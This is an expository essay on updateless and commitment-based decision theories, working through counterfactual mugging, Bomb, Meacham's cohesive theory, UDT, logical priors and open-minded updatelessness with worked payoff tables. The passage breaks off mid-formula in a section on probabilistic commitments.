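An updateless agent who sees a million dollars in box B takes that box alone, because she follows the policy that was best before she saw anything. Meacham proposes that an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, which leads to the same choice. Both views resemble the everyday rule "do what you would have committed to", but that rule doesn't determine a choice until someone specifies when the agent makes the imagined commitment and which probabilities she uses.

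### How the date changes the advice

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

Suppose the predictor's forecasts are always right. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the forecasts are right with probability *p*, paying is the better policy whenever *p* is above 0.505. After losing the toss, the agent knows that she will get nothing for her $100, so under both CDT and EDT she should keep it.

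A commitment can also be judged from points between "before" and "after", because people often learn things in stages. Suppose the predictor tosses the coin on Monday and approaches the agent on Friday. In between, the agent hears about the toss but doesn't know why it matters. If her credence in heads is *q*, the policy of paying is worth 10,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*) dollars, which is positive when *q* is above 1/101.

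| Date of the imagined commitment | Credence in heads | Value of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the toss | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| Monday, after a rumour of tails | 0.05 | $405 | Pay |
| Tuesday, after a good witness reports tails | 0.005 | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| Wednesday, after she sees the coin | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

A reader commenting on Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (online by July 2026) suggested that the agent should imagine committing at any time before she learned through experience that she would face the problem. All four dates in the table meet that condition, but they lead to conflicting advice. A formal theory therefore has to specify a particular date or, as most updateless theories do, a particular prior.

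### Choosing a policy by the prior

An agent who maximises at each moment chooses the act *a* with the highest *E*[*u* | *x*, *a*], where *x* is what she has observed. An updateless agent uses her prior to choose

$$\text{a policy } \pi \text{ that maximises } E[u \mid \pi],$$

and then performs π(*x*), the act that this policy prescribes for what she has observed. Both formulas have a causal version, which replaces conditioning on the act or policy with intervening on it.

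In most everyday problems the two methods agree. One can split the value of a policy into a sum over possible observations:

$$E[u \mid \pi] = \sum_{x} P(x \mid \pi)\, E[u \mid x, \pi].$$

An agent can maximise expected utility separately for each observation, as an updating agent does, if the chance of each observation is the same under every policy and what follows an observation depends only on the act the policy prescribes for it. For example, a motorist can decide what to do at a red light without considering what she would have done at a green one.

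The methods can disagree when the agent's payoff or situation depends on her whole policy. In counterfactual mugging, what she gets if the coin lands heads depends on what she would do under her policy if it landed tails. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, her chance of seeing the million depends on what she would do if she saw it.

An updateless agent need not have made any plan. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates two questions: from which standpoint an agent selects a policy, and whether she is bound by an earlier plan if she later prefers something else. Resolute choice is an answer to the second question. Someone who never thought about coin tosses until Friday has no plan to stick to, but she can still work out which policy is best according to her prior.

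### Evidential blackmail and Bomb

The date also matters in *evidential blackmail*, in which a researcher writes to an investing program only if either a scandal has happened or the program would pay her, but not both. Under the prior, a policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average and a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million. Before any letter arrives, the program's policy is no evidence about the scandal, so a program that follows EDT would give up as much as $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse. Once it has the letter, it pays, because programs that receive the letter lose $100 million if they pay and $150 million if they refuse. But a program that would pay receives the letter 996 times in 1,000, compared with four times for one that would refuse. CDT recommends refusing both before and after the letter arrives.

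Soares and Fallenstein use this case to challenge Ellery Eells's defence of EDT. David Lewis had objected that EDT recommends "managing the news", that is, choosing acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them. Eells replied that an agent who knows enough about her own motives will usually not do this. Such knowledge does not help here, because the letter guarantees that paying and the scandal do not both occur.

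The philosopher William MacAskill devised a third case, *Bomb*, as an objection to FDT. In Schmied's version, the agent is the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb, which will take her hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, put a real bomb in the left-hand box if and only if he predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. His predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She sees a bomb in the left-hand box, and it will burn her to death if she takes that box.

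Suppose the cleaning is as bad for her as losing $100, and burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion. Under the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $1 billion, far less than a cent, while a policy of taking the right-hand box costs almost exactly $100. The right-hand policy would be better only if burning to death were worse for her than losing $10²⁶. An updateless agent therefore takes the left-hand box even though she sees the bomb in it, and burns to death when she could have taken the other box and done the cleaning. Someone who would accept no risk of burning to avoid housework would choose the right-hand box even beforehand, but Schmied notes that one can rebuild the case for her with a milder harm.

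The next table separates each case into possibilities that the agent's policy does not affect.

| Case | Possibility | Prior probability | Pay, or take left | Refuse, or take right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Heads | 0.5 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |
| Evidential blackmail | No scandal | 0.996 | −$100 million | $0 |
| Evidential blackmail | Scandal | 0.004 | −$150 million | −$150 million |
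| Bomb | Predictor right | 1 − 10⁻²⁴ | $0 | −$100 |
| Bomb | Predictor wrong | 10⁻²⁴ | −$1 billion | $0 |

In the blackmail case, refusing is at least as good whether or not the scandal has happened, so the program can reject paying without weighing one possibility against the other. In the other two cases, the policy that is best by the prior does worse on tails, or when the predictor is wrong, so the agent gives something up in her actual situation because of how well the policy does elsewhere. The blackmail case is therefore a good reason to compare policies, but it gives little support to the more controversial advice in the other two.

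### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* ranks comprehensive strategies, which give an act for every possible decision problem. Let *ic* be the agent's initial credences and *iu* her initial utilities. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy *S* is

$$\mathrm{CoEU}(S) = \sum_{w} ic(w : S)\, iu(w),$$

where *w* ranges over possible worlds. The expression *ic*(*w* : *S*) stands for her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*. An evidential version conditions on *S*, and a causal version asks what following *S* would bring about. In either version, the agent performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for her present decision problem.

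She still acts on what she has learned. A decision problem includes her current credences, so a strategy can prescribe one act for someone who is sure of tails and another for someone who is not. She uses her evidence to work out which of the strategy's instructions applies, but not to rank the strategies. Meacham adds that the theory doesn't require willpower, foresight or an earlier resolution, because it only prescribes acts, as CDT and EDT do.

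He considers three readings of "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but it seems arbitrary to give those more authority than, say, her last. They could be the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, called *ur-priors*. Some philosophers hold that ur-priors are the same for every rational agent, and others that they may differ. Dennis Whitcomb suggested the third reading, that they are the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

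A second version of the theory uses the agent's current utilities and allows her to be unsure what her initial credences were:

$$\mathrm{CoEU}_2(S) = \sum_{i} cr(ic_i) \sum_{w} ic_i(w : S)\, u(w).$$

Here *cr* is her current credence and each *ic*ᵢ is a set of initial credences she thinks she might have had. Suppose an agent who has seen tails thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she started with a credence of 0.5 in heads, and a 0.7 probability that she started with 0.005. The policy of paying is worth 0.3 × $4,950 − 0.7 × $49.50, or about $1,450. She therefore pays, even though her current credence in heads is zero.

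Meacham acknowledges that his rules also have counterintuitive results. One concerns an alcoholic who believes that she will probably start drinking if she goes to a bar. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, staying at home is worth 0, drinking is worth −100, and she thinks she would drink with probability 0.8. Going is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100, or −78, so a sophisticated chooser stays at home. But the best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the cohesive theory she should go. The theory ranks each strategy by how well she would do if she followed it, which makes it a poor guide when she expects not to follow the best one.

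### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In the later *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalls that he first looked in this direction because of problems about how an observer should reason when she does not know which of several observers she is. The theory then seemed to solve counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem and cooperation between copies as well.

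UDT treats the agent as a program that has access to its own source code and receives its observations as strings of symbols. One can write its rule as choosing the function *f* from inputs to outputs that maximises

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{the program computes } f)\, U(w),$$

where *w* is a complete history of the world. The program then looks up its actual input and returns what *f* gives for it.

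In counterfactual mugging, this rule and Meacham's both recommend paying. They differ first in what the agent supposes when she compares policies. Meacham's agent supposes, either causally or evidentially, that she follows a certain strategy. A UDT agent, like an FDT agent, supposes that a computation has a certain result wherever it runs. In the twin dilemma, an agent following the causal version of the cohesive theory therefore defects, as an updateless CDT agent does, while a UDT agent cooperates.

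Meacham's theory and UDT also treat evidence differently. Meacham's agent updates her credences and then follows the strategy's instruction for someone with those credences, so two observations that leave her with the same credences, utilities and options must lead to the same act. A UDT program can return different outputs for any two distinct inputs and never has to update.

Finally, the function *U* applies to whole histories of the world. Meacham's theory places no such limit on what the agent can value.

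Both theories need a prior, which the agent's situation does not supply. Abram Demski, who defends much of UDT in *Coherent Care*, considers this a real drawback. EDT needs only the agent's current state of mind and her options, and CDT needs these plus causal information. UDT identifies the best way of deciding for a given problem and prior, but not a single way that is best for every such problem. The drawback is small if one already thinks of agents as having priors, as in many Bayesian models. Even then, someone must say which mathematical truths the prior should include. If the predictor uses the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin, paying has an expected value of $4,950 under a prior that does not include the digit, and −$100 under one that does, if the digit's parity counts as tails.

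### Paying for what did not happen

Many critics object that an updateless agent accepts losses for the sake of outcomes she knows are not actual. On tails, nobody receives $10,000. In Bomb, when the agent burns, no other version of her is enjoying a clean living room. According to Schmied, MacAskill considers Bomb a knock-out blow to FDT, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT, calls its recommendation "insane".

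Meacham responds to a version of this complaint, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is right. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent already does that. And if critics are asking why anyone should accept cohesive decision theory, he answers that it is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice.

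That last answer makes Bomb an objection again, since few people find it intuitively correct to take the bomb. A defender could deny that such intuitions settle anything. *How to not do decision theory backwards* rejects collecting strong intuitions about cases and looking for a theory that fits them. It argues that we should weigh the reasons for each act, and that a feeling that some verdict is crazy is not one of those reasons. But this standard also rules out the intuition that one should pay the driver or leave the thousand dollars. And the reason against taking the bomb, that it will kill the agent, can easily be stated without appealing to intuition.

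Another defence is that agents who would take the left-hand box almost never see a bomb in it. This is true, and it explains why the policy is good, but it does not help the unlucky agent who does see the bomb. Schmied, who supports FDT, says that its supporters should tell that agent what to do and why.

Some defenders argue that she is probably a simulation. Suppose the predictor made his forecast by running one exact simulation of her looking at a bomb. If she is the kind of agent who takes the left-hand box, her simulated self is certain to see a bomb, while her real self will see one only once in a trillion trillion times. On seeing a bomb, she should therefore be almost sure that she is the simulation. If she cares about the real person, taking the left-hand box saves that person some cleaning, and even a follower of CDT could recommend it. But this argument depends on the predictor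 using a simulation. Schmied leaves the simulation out of his version because the problem does not need it. If the predictor had studied her diaries instead, she would have no reason to doubt that the bomb is real.

Others reply that the outcomes she pays for are real too, perhaps because both results of the toss occur in different parts of a very large universe. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai said that his first post on UDT was explicit about its metaphysical assumptions. Schmied's *Decision theory and metaphysics* goes further, holding that the full view makes no sense without such assumptions. If both results do occur and the agent cares equally about what happens in each place, then paying $100 so that someone else receives $10,000 is ordinary generosity, and she can conclude this after updating. If only one result occurs, this reply gives her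 no reason to pay.

Demski offers a compromise in which the answer depends on what the agent cares about. He groups possible worlds according to what she might turn out to value, and accepts a policy only if no other policy does at least as well in every group and better in at least one. If all the worlds are in one group, she must choose the policy with the highest expected value under the prior, so she pays the $100. If she wants money only in the real world, whichever that is, heads and tails belong to different groups. Paying is then better in one group and refusing is better in the other, so she may refuse.

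Applied to the earlier table, this test requires the program to refuse to pay the blackmailer even if scandal and no scandal are in different groups, because paying is worse in one group and no better in the other. In Bomb, an agent may take the right-hand box if she separates the worlds in which the predictor is right from those in which he is wrong. Demski says that he has not worked out this proposal completely. It explains why someone might confidently refuse the blackmailer yet hesitate to pay the mugger. But the agent could call almost any fact part of what she cares about, and if she does this for every fact, she is back to updating on everything.

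### Values about "me, here"

Wei Dai himself argues that caring especially about oneself is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values would want to change them. Philosophers call these values *indexical*, because words like "me", "here" and "now" refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. UDT avoids the problem only by assuming, through the form of its utility function, that agents have no indexical values, although humans seem to have them.

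Suppose a machine will duplicate a selfish woman tonight. Tomorrow, one of the two resulting people, A, will find a button that gives her $100 and takes $1,000 from the other, B. Tonight the woman expects to become both people and cares about them equally, so she would bind herself not to press the button, because pressing it would cost them $900 in total. Tomorrow A will still be selfish, but she will care only about A, so she will want to press it.

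A utility function over complete histories of the world can count A's money and B's money, but no fact in the history identifies one of them as "me". Choosing by a prior that contains no observations also leaves this out, because the agent has not yet learned which person she is. A selfish person facing the mugger cares about the particular person standing there after the coin has landed tails, and UDT cannot represent this concern. Its advice may look bizarre to her partly because it is based on values she does not hold.

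UDT also turns some questions about probability into questions about preference. Suppose the machine makes a second copy only if a fair coin lands tails, and everyone who wakes up is offered a bet that loses $4 on heads and wins $3 on tails. If the agent adds up the copies' winnings, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × −$4 + 0.5 × $6, or $1. If she averages them, it is worth 0.5 × −$4 + 0.5 × $3, or −$0.50. Her choice therefore depends on how she values a world with more copies of her in it, and she doesn't need to assign a probability to tails given that she is awake. Wei Dai asks whether this treatment is right and, if so, where such preferences are supposed to come from.

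The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that it is always sensible to precommit to caring about one's copies, so it is irrational not to care about them. She compared the conflict between copies to that between the earlier and later selves of someone who discounts the future inconsistently, and suggested that rational agents would resolve both by negotiating with themselves. Her reply works well for the duplicated woman, who can make the commitment tonight, but less well for people who never shared a past in which to commit. An agent reasoning from a prior with no observations might turn out to be anyone, and a selfish person may reasonably ask why a bargain that nobody made should bind her.

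These and other open problems have left Wei Dai unsure whether UDT is even on the right track.

### Commitment theory and the meaning of "rational"

Schmied's proposal would let people accept most updateless advice without agreeing that it is rational to take the bomb. His post discusses the decision theories developed on the online forum LessWrong, the best known of which are UDT and FDT. He suggests that their supporters have been studying commitment rather than rational choice. Decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational, and *commitment theory* would study how we should, in his words, "force our future selves to be irrational".

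Schmied starts from what he calls the *great commitment*, a decision made now to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He thinks that this commitment is beneficial by definition, and that what remains is to find out what it covers. He thinks people can make it in the same way that they tell themselves to get up early and then do so. In his retelling of Bomb, the agent lunges for the right-hand box and finds that she cannot take it, because she would be betraying her past self. He concedes that whether real people could go that far is an empirical question.

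Schmied claims that the great commitment gives the same practical advice as FDT. Yudkowsky denied this in the comments on Schmied's site. A follower of CDT who makes the commitment becomes a follower of son of CDT, which does no better than CDT against predictors whose information predates the change. Schmied answered that before people made the commitment, nobody was predicting them accurately enough for the difference to matter. That is plausible for human beings, but it does not establish that the two theories agree, since someone may well have copied a computer program's code before the program made the commitment.

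Another reader pointed out that a commitment made today seems to cover only what one learns after today. In the first table, someone who makes the great commitment on Wednesday has already seen that the coin landed tails, and by her credences that day it would be bad to commit to paying. To end up paying, she would have to include commitments that would have been good on Sunday, and nothing about her situation on Wednesday makes including them beneficial by definition. Schmied deliberately leaves the content of the commitment vague, and he reassures a worried reader that she can later decide she never meant anything crazy by it. But if she may reinterpret the commitment once she sees the bomb, it will not make her take the left-hand box.

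The philosopher Kenny Easwaran also separates two questions, but he treats both as questions about rationality: which act is rational, and which decision algorithm is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm need not output the rational act. He compares this to the dispute in ethics over whether to judge each act by its consequences or to judge the rules people follow. Yudkowsky objected that FDT takes the agent's algorithm as fixed and determines what it should output, rather than comparing algorithms. On his view, FDT and CDT therefore give rival answers to the same question.

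If committing means binding, there is good reason to separate the questions. Wolfgang Schwarz observes that someone who binds herself to take one box turns her later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision. Everyone can agree that she should bind herself, but it does not follow that an agent who is still free to choose should take one box. Schmied's agent, whose hand stops short of the right-hand box, seems to be bound in this sense.

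Wei Dai replied to Schmied that the proposal concedes too much. He argued that the word "rational" is central to the question of what people should do, and he did not want to accept that people should make their future selves irrational while a more elegant account, on which they do what is rational at all times, had not been ruled out. Schmied answered that one could instead say that rationality has two facets, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. He added that he did not want LessWrong's decision theorists to adopt the proposal, and had meant it as a way to begin a conversation with people who reject their view. Wei Dai doubted that this was worthwhile if it attracted more interest in the short run but caused more confusion about the concept later.

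Saying that rationality has two facets does not help the agent who is looking at the bomb, because she can take only one box, and the right-hand box is rational under one facet and the left-hand box under the other. If she should take the right-hand box, commitment theory is no guide for anyone who can still choose. If she should take the left-hand box, commitment theory competes with CDT after all, and its defenders must explain why her prior should outweigh what she can see.

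## Commitments by agents with limited knowledge and computing time

To choose the best policy by her prior, an agent must have worked out enough of what follows from her beliefs to know where each policy leads. She must also compare every policy, and there are usually far too many. If she will make twenty yes-or-no observations and then choose between two actions, each policy must specify an action for about a million possible sequences of observations, so the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits. Finally, her prior must cover every possibility that matters, including any she has never thought of.

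No real agent can do all this. If there are too many policies to compare, she can settle for a good one. Unfinished reasoning and possibilities she hasn't considered are harder to handle, because they affect the standpoint from which she is supposed to judge her commitments.

### A bet on a digit of pi

Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so it cannot represent *logical uncertainty*, such as doubt about a sum one has not worked out. Yet someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of π can reasonably think it as likely to be odd as even.

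Counterfactual mugging can use this digit instead of a coin, with odd counting as tails. Paying is then worth $4,950 before the agent computes the digit and −$100 once she finds that it is odd. She therefore has a reason to commit before she calculates, or never to calculate at all. But suppose she can also enter a quiz that pays $1,000 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even.

| What she does | Value with the predictor | Value in the quiz |
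|---|---|---|
| Never computes the digit, and pays | $4,950 | $500 |
| Computes it, then does whatever looks best | $0 | $1,000 |
| Commits to paying, then computes it | $4,950 | $1,000 |

The last row is the best, so knowing the digit doesn't harm her if she commits beforehand. But she can commit this precisely only if she foresees both the predictor and the quiz. Otherwise she has to decide in general whether to act on the digit, without knowing what it will be useful for.

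She can also commit too early. Suppose she binds herself to pay any predictor who uses a digit she has not yet computed. A dishonest predictor can compute digits in advance and approach her only about odd ones, collecting $100 each time with no risk of owing her $10,000. If she had thought of this before committing, she would still have paid at first. If the predictor cheats with probability *r*, paying is worth 4,950(1 − *r*) − 100*r* dollars, which is positive unless *r* is above about 0.98. But she could have committed to stop paying after a long run of odd digits.

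### Thin logical priors

With an ordinary coin, the agent can avoid these timing problems by keeping one fixed prior for choosing policies. Before the toss, she weighs what happens if the coin lands heads against what happens if it lands tails, so in effect she cares about both. If she instead updated on tails, she would give no weight to heads and would act as if her utility function had changed. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* explains why keeping a fixed prior is difficult with mathematical facts.

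An agent with limited computing time also gives weight to mathematically impossible worlds, such as one in which a digit of π that is actually odd is even, until her calculations rule them out. To keep these weights fixed, she needs a prior over mathematical claims that doesn't change while she thinks. But she has to calculate that prior, and the longer she spends on it, the more mathematical facts it tends to reflect.

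Benson-Tilsen's example is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by simulating a market in which many small programs bet on them. Early on, its probability that a distant binary digit of π is 1 will be about one half. Given enough time, it will be close to 0 or 1, because some of the programs will have computed the digit and bet accordingly. The agent never explicitly conditioned on the digit, so she cannot undo the update by removing evidence. If the digit turns out to be 0, she also cannot get sensible probabilities from the market for the case where it is 1, and she needs those to compare policies.

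A *thin* logical prior would solve this problem. The agent could compute it ever more precisely without the prior incorporating new mathematical facts. She would enter the results of calculations explicitly, and the prior would give probabilities for everything else given any finite list of results, including false ones. It would also have to give reasonable estimates of what each policy leads to. These requirements are hard to combine (Benson-Tilsen asks, "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?"), because working out what a policy leads to often takes mathematics.

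A "small" prior is easier to construct. It is a finite state of belief that the agent computes once and then uses to decide, among other things, which calculations to run and what to do with their results. A follower of CDT does much the same when she rewrites herself. An agent with a small prior is probably reflectively stable, meaning that she would not choose to replace her decision theory, but only trivially, since all one can say about her behaviour is that she does whatever seemed best at one particular moment. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if it included enough knowledge to learn from later calculations and people understood it well.

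Benson-Tilsen allows a thin prior to include some mathematical facts from the start. If it includes a digit, the agent will refuse to pay a predictor who uses that digit, without any conflict between her earlier and later selves. But somebody then has to decide which facts to include. For uncertainty about the world, the standard choice is the maximum-entropy distribution, which is as spread out as the given information allows and so adds nothing to it. Benson-Tilsen wants a counterpart for logical information but does not have one. He suspects that what makes a thin prior good may depend partly on human judgement. If so, there may be no purely mathematical answer to whether the agent should value paying at $4,950 or −$100.

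### Choosing which information to act on

Martín Soto, who worked on this problem with Demski, has formalised commitments that use some information and ignore the rest. He says an agent updates on a piece of information if different information would have changed some of her decisions. This is broader than the usual meaning of updating. A motorist who stops only at red lights updates on the light in Soto's sense, even if she chose that policy using her prior.

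Let *S* be the set of all the information the agent could update on. Each commitment corresponds to a subset of *S*, the facts she will not let her acts depend on. If *S* consists of three facts, *p*, *q* and *r*, there are eight possible commitments. The empty subset is no commitment, and the whole of *S* commits her to the same acts whatever she learns. Ignoring only *p* leaves her more responsive than ignoring both *p* and *q*. But ignoring only *p* and ignoring only *q* are not comparable, because each lets her use a fact that the other rules out. Agents therefore cannot always be ranked by how updateless they are.

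If there are infinitely many facts, most subsets are too irregular for any finite program to pick out, so the agent can commit only to those that some program describes. She also doesn't know everything in *S*, or exactly which facts a given program would let through. She can examine the program further before committing to it, but doing so gives her more information that may affect her decision. So at each step she must choose between thinking more and committing. Soto doubts that refining the formalism would settle this choice.

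*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no neutral rule can tell an agent which facts to use in its decisions. Learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use doesn't solve the problem. If the choice depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has already given up the advantage of ignoring it, and otherwise it has made the choice in ignorance.

Suppose two agents must each choose a general policy on whether to act on the trillionth digit of π, and that using it freely would be worth $200 to each. Ignoring the digit is worth $4,950 times the probability of meeting the predictor. The first agent puts this probability at 10%, so she values ignoring the digit at $495 and commits to doing so. The second puts it at 1%, so she values ignoring the digit at $49.50 and uses it. Each is right by her own prior, and any argument that might bring their priors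 together uses information they have not yet decided whether to act on.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to remain ignorant, because they respond to new information as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his talk of agents being "scared" of information was a caricature. He had in mind a trade-off over whether to let an act depend on a fact. Doing so helps the agent respond well in some situations but exposes her to exploitation in others, and different priors still lead to different choices. Yudkowsky's point therefore removes the reason to avoid learning, as in the last row of the table above, but it does not explain how an agent with a poor prior could get a better one.

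One reader proposed that an agent should update on her own calculations but not on her observations. She would then always have reason to think clearly, and she would still do well in ordinary cases of prediction. She would lose only in cases like the bet on π, which the reader expected to be rare, and she might avoid some of those losses through a binding act, such as building another agent.

Soto gave three replies. First, philosophers following W. V. Quine deny that there is a sharp boundary between facts known by reasoning and facts known by observation. Second, other agents might not accept the same boundary, and bargaining can produce situations equivalent to the bet on π. Third, the agent would have to choose her binding act before she had thought much about anything. The reader answered that the boundary is clear enough once one specifies an agent's prior and the channel through which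 her observations arrive, and that he was willing to accept the losses. His rule is definite, which is an advantage over the alternatives. But under it, the agent pays when the predictor tosses a coin and refuses when the predictor uses a digit of π, although a policy of paying was worth $4,950 beforehand in both cases.

### Becoming aware of a new possibility

In all these proposals, the agent can at least list the possibilities she is unsure about. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, considers an agent who has overlooked one. Its example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" by driving straight on. A predictor moves first, and the agent, Alice, sees his move before making her own. Her payoff is −10 if they crash, −1 if she swerves when he dares, and 0 if she dares when he swerves.

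A normal predictor perfectly foresees Alice's policy and makes his best reply. He swerves if she will dare whatever he does, and dares if she will swerve on seeing him dare. Alice knows of no other kind of predictor, so she expects to lose nothing by always daring and commits to it. Then she sees the predictor dare, which she had thought impossible. She now suspects that he may be "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever her policy is.

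A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan, so she crashes. She may even be unable to follow her plan, for example if she discovers that the rules forbid the act it prescribes. An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what prior she should have started with had she known of the new possibility, and switches to the best policy by that prior among those consistent with her past actions. If *c* is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth −10*c* to Alice, while swerving when he dares is worth −1.

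| Revised prior probability *c* | Always dare | Swerve if he dares | What open-minded Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Dares |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 0.20 | −2 | −1 | Swerves |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | Swerves |

The top row shows that she is still updateless. A normal predictor would have swerved if he had foreseen her daring, so if she now dares, the man in front of her must be crazy and she will crash. She dares anyway, because daring was the better policy by the revised prior. Open-mindedness leads her to revise her prior to include a possibility she had overlooked, but not to abandon the resulting policy when she has the bad luck to face a crazy man.

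When *c* is 0.2, a normal predictor can exploit her. He foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, so he dares, which makes her think of them, and she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that prevents this by keeping the old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. In this game, such an agent always dares, which is worth −2 by the revised prior. No rule can in general be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because it does better on average.

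In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader said that other agents would deliberately act crazy to change Alice's prior, and so her behaviour. A co-author answered that they could only make her aware of things she would have wanted to know from the start. If she had known of crazy predictors all along, she would have planned to swerve anyway. The reader replied that the same is true of ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats would also have planned to give in if she had known a threat was coming. The co-author's answer is convincing only if Alice can set *c* without being swayed by the act that made her think of it. If seeing one predictor dare makes crazy predictors seem common, a normal predictor can raise *c* from 0.05 to 0.2 and so make her swerve.

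It is also unclear how she should set *c*. A rule called reverse Bayesianism requires her to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about. If she had assigned probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to two types of predictor and now assigns 1/4 to a new type, the old ones become 1/2 and 1/4. But the rule doesn't determine what probability the new type should get, which is what matters in Alice's game. Some philosophers also reject the rule because becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, asks whether the standard arguments for updating on evidence can supply a better rule. He finds that they support several rules, some too weak and others too strong, and concludes that growing awareness constrains an agent's beliefs much less than new evidence does.

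A second reader thought that Alice should have assigned some probability from the start to all her specific hypotheses being wrong. The author agreed that this could prevent some bad commitments, but said that Alice would still have to decide what to do when a specific new possibility occurred to her. The reader who had raised the problem of crazy acts also doubted that anyone can reconstruct a prior that contains all her present reasoning but none of her observations. The author conceded that nobody knows how to set logical priors, but pointed out that every theory that uses them has this problem. Meacham's cohesive theory has it too, since it has the agent estimate her initial credences in a similar way.

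*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging in which every request depends on the same coin toss. With the earlier figures, a hundred requests would cost the agent $10,000, although paying each time is a good policy under a prior that gives heads a probability of one half. A closed-minded agent must keep paying even if she realises that she should never have given heads such a high probability.

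### Precommitment in learning agents

An agent who learns from experience might not need to be given the right prior. Kosoy and Demski discussed this possibility in comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy argued that decision theorists go wrong by taking the agent's model of the world as given, since real agents have to learn everything they know. Reinforcement learning algorithms tend to repeat whatever has earned a reward, so any of them will settle on taking one box if the agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because taking one box makes money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there.

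Repetition doesn't help in the same way with counterfactual mugging. The agent sees what she does when the coin lands tails and what she receives when it lands heads, but never both for the same toss, so it is unclear how she could learn that the predictor's payments depend on what she would have done. Kosoy suggested letting her precommit so that she can test this. Suppose she commits to paying in 100 rounds and makes no commitment in another 100. With a fair coin and an honest predictor, she will gain about $495,000 in the committed rounds and nothing in the others.

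Demski worried that an agent would make stupid commitments before it had learned enough about the world and "screw itself up forever". Kosoy replied that commitments must expire after a finite time. This limits the damage from any one commitment, since an agent that pays a fraud for ten rounds loses at most $1,000. But a ten-day commitment is useless if the predictor tosses the coin today and asks for the money next month.

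Demski agreed that expiry usually works, except when agents gain by committing before others do, but he disliked having to choose an arbitrary cut-off. Kosoy thought the agent might choose it herself as she went along, and Demski suggested she could also name a date by which she would set the time limit. He pointed to a similar difficulty with logical inductors. Suppose that on day *n* the agent follows a policy chosen with only *f*(*n*) days of thinking, where *f* grows slowly. If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, then on day 1,000 she uses about ten days of thinking. With a slower function, she bases her policy on fewer facts and so keeps more of the benefits of committing early, but she also takes longer to perform well.

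They also discussed a predictor who thinks more slowly than the agent. Demski proposed that the agent could make her choice early, while the predictor can still follow her reasoning, and then continue thinking about other things. She could spend the first part of her time practising on smaller problems to learn when this is worthwhile. Kosoy described a way to do this in which the agent learns from experience that the predictor will cooperate if she avoids long calculations and cooperates herself.

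Kosoy was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging. An agent that expected such problems might instead create a successor that can precommit. An agent can learn whether a predictor rewards commitments, but only if similar cases recur and the agent can survive its mistakes. The stranded hitchhiker cannot learn this way because he gets only one chance.

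### Keeping a probabilistic commitment while learning

Computer scientists have made more definite progress with a narrower kind of commitment, in which the agent promises a result but remains free to choose how to achieve it. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, study an agent who promises, for example, to free up a tool by a certain time so that another agent can plan to use it. She knows only that her environment is one of *K* Markov decision processes, models in which each act in each state yields a reward and leads to other states with fixed probabilities. She can rule out some of these models as she goes along.

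Her commitment consists of a set of target states Φ, a time *T* and a probability *p*. She may use only policies π for which

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(S_T \in \Phi \mid S_0 = s_0;\, k) \ge p \quad \text{for every possible environment } k,$$

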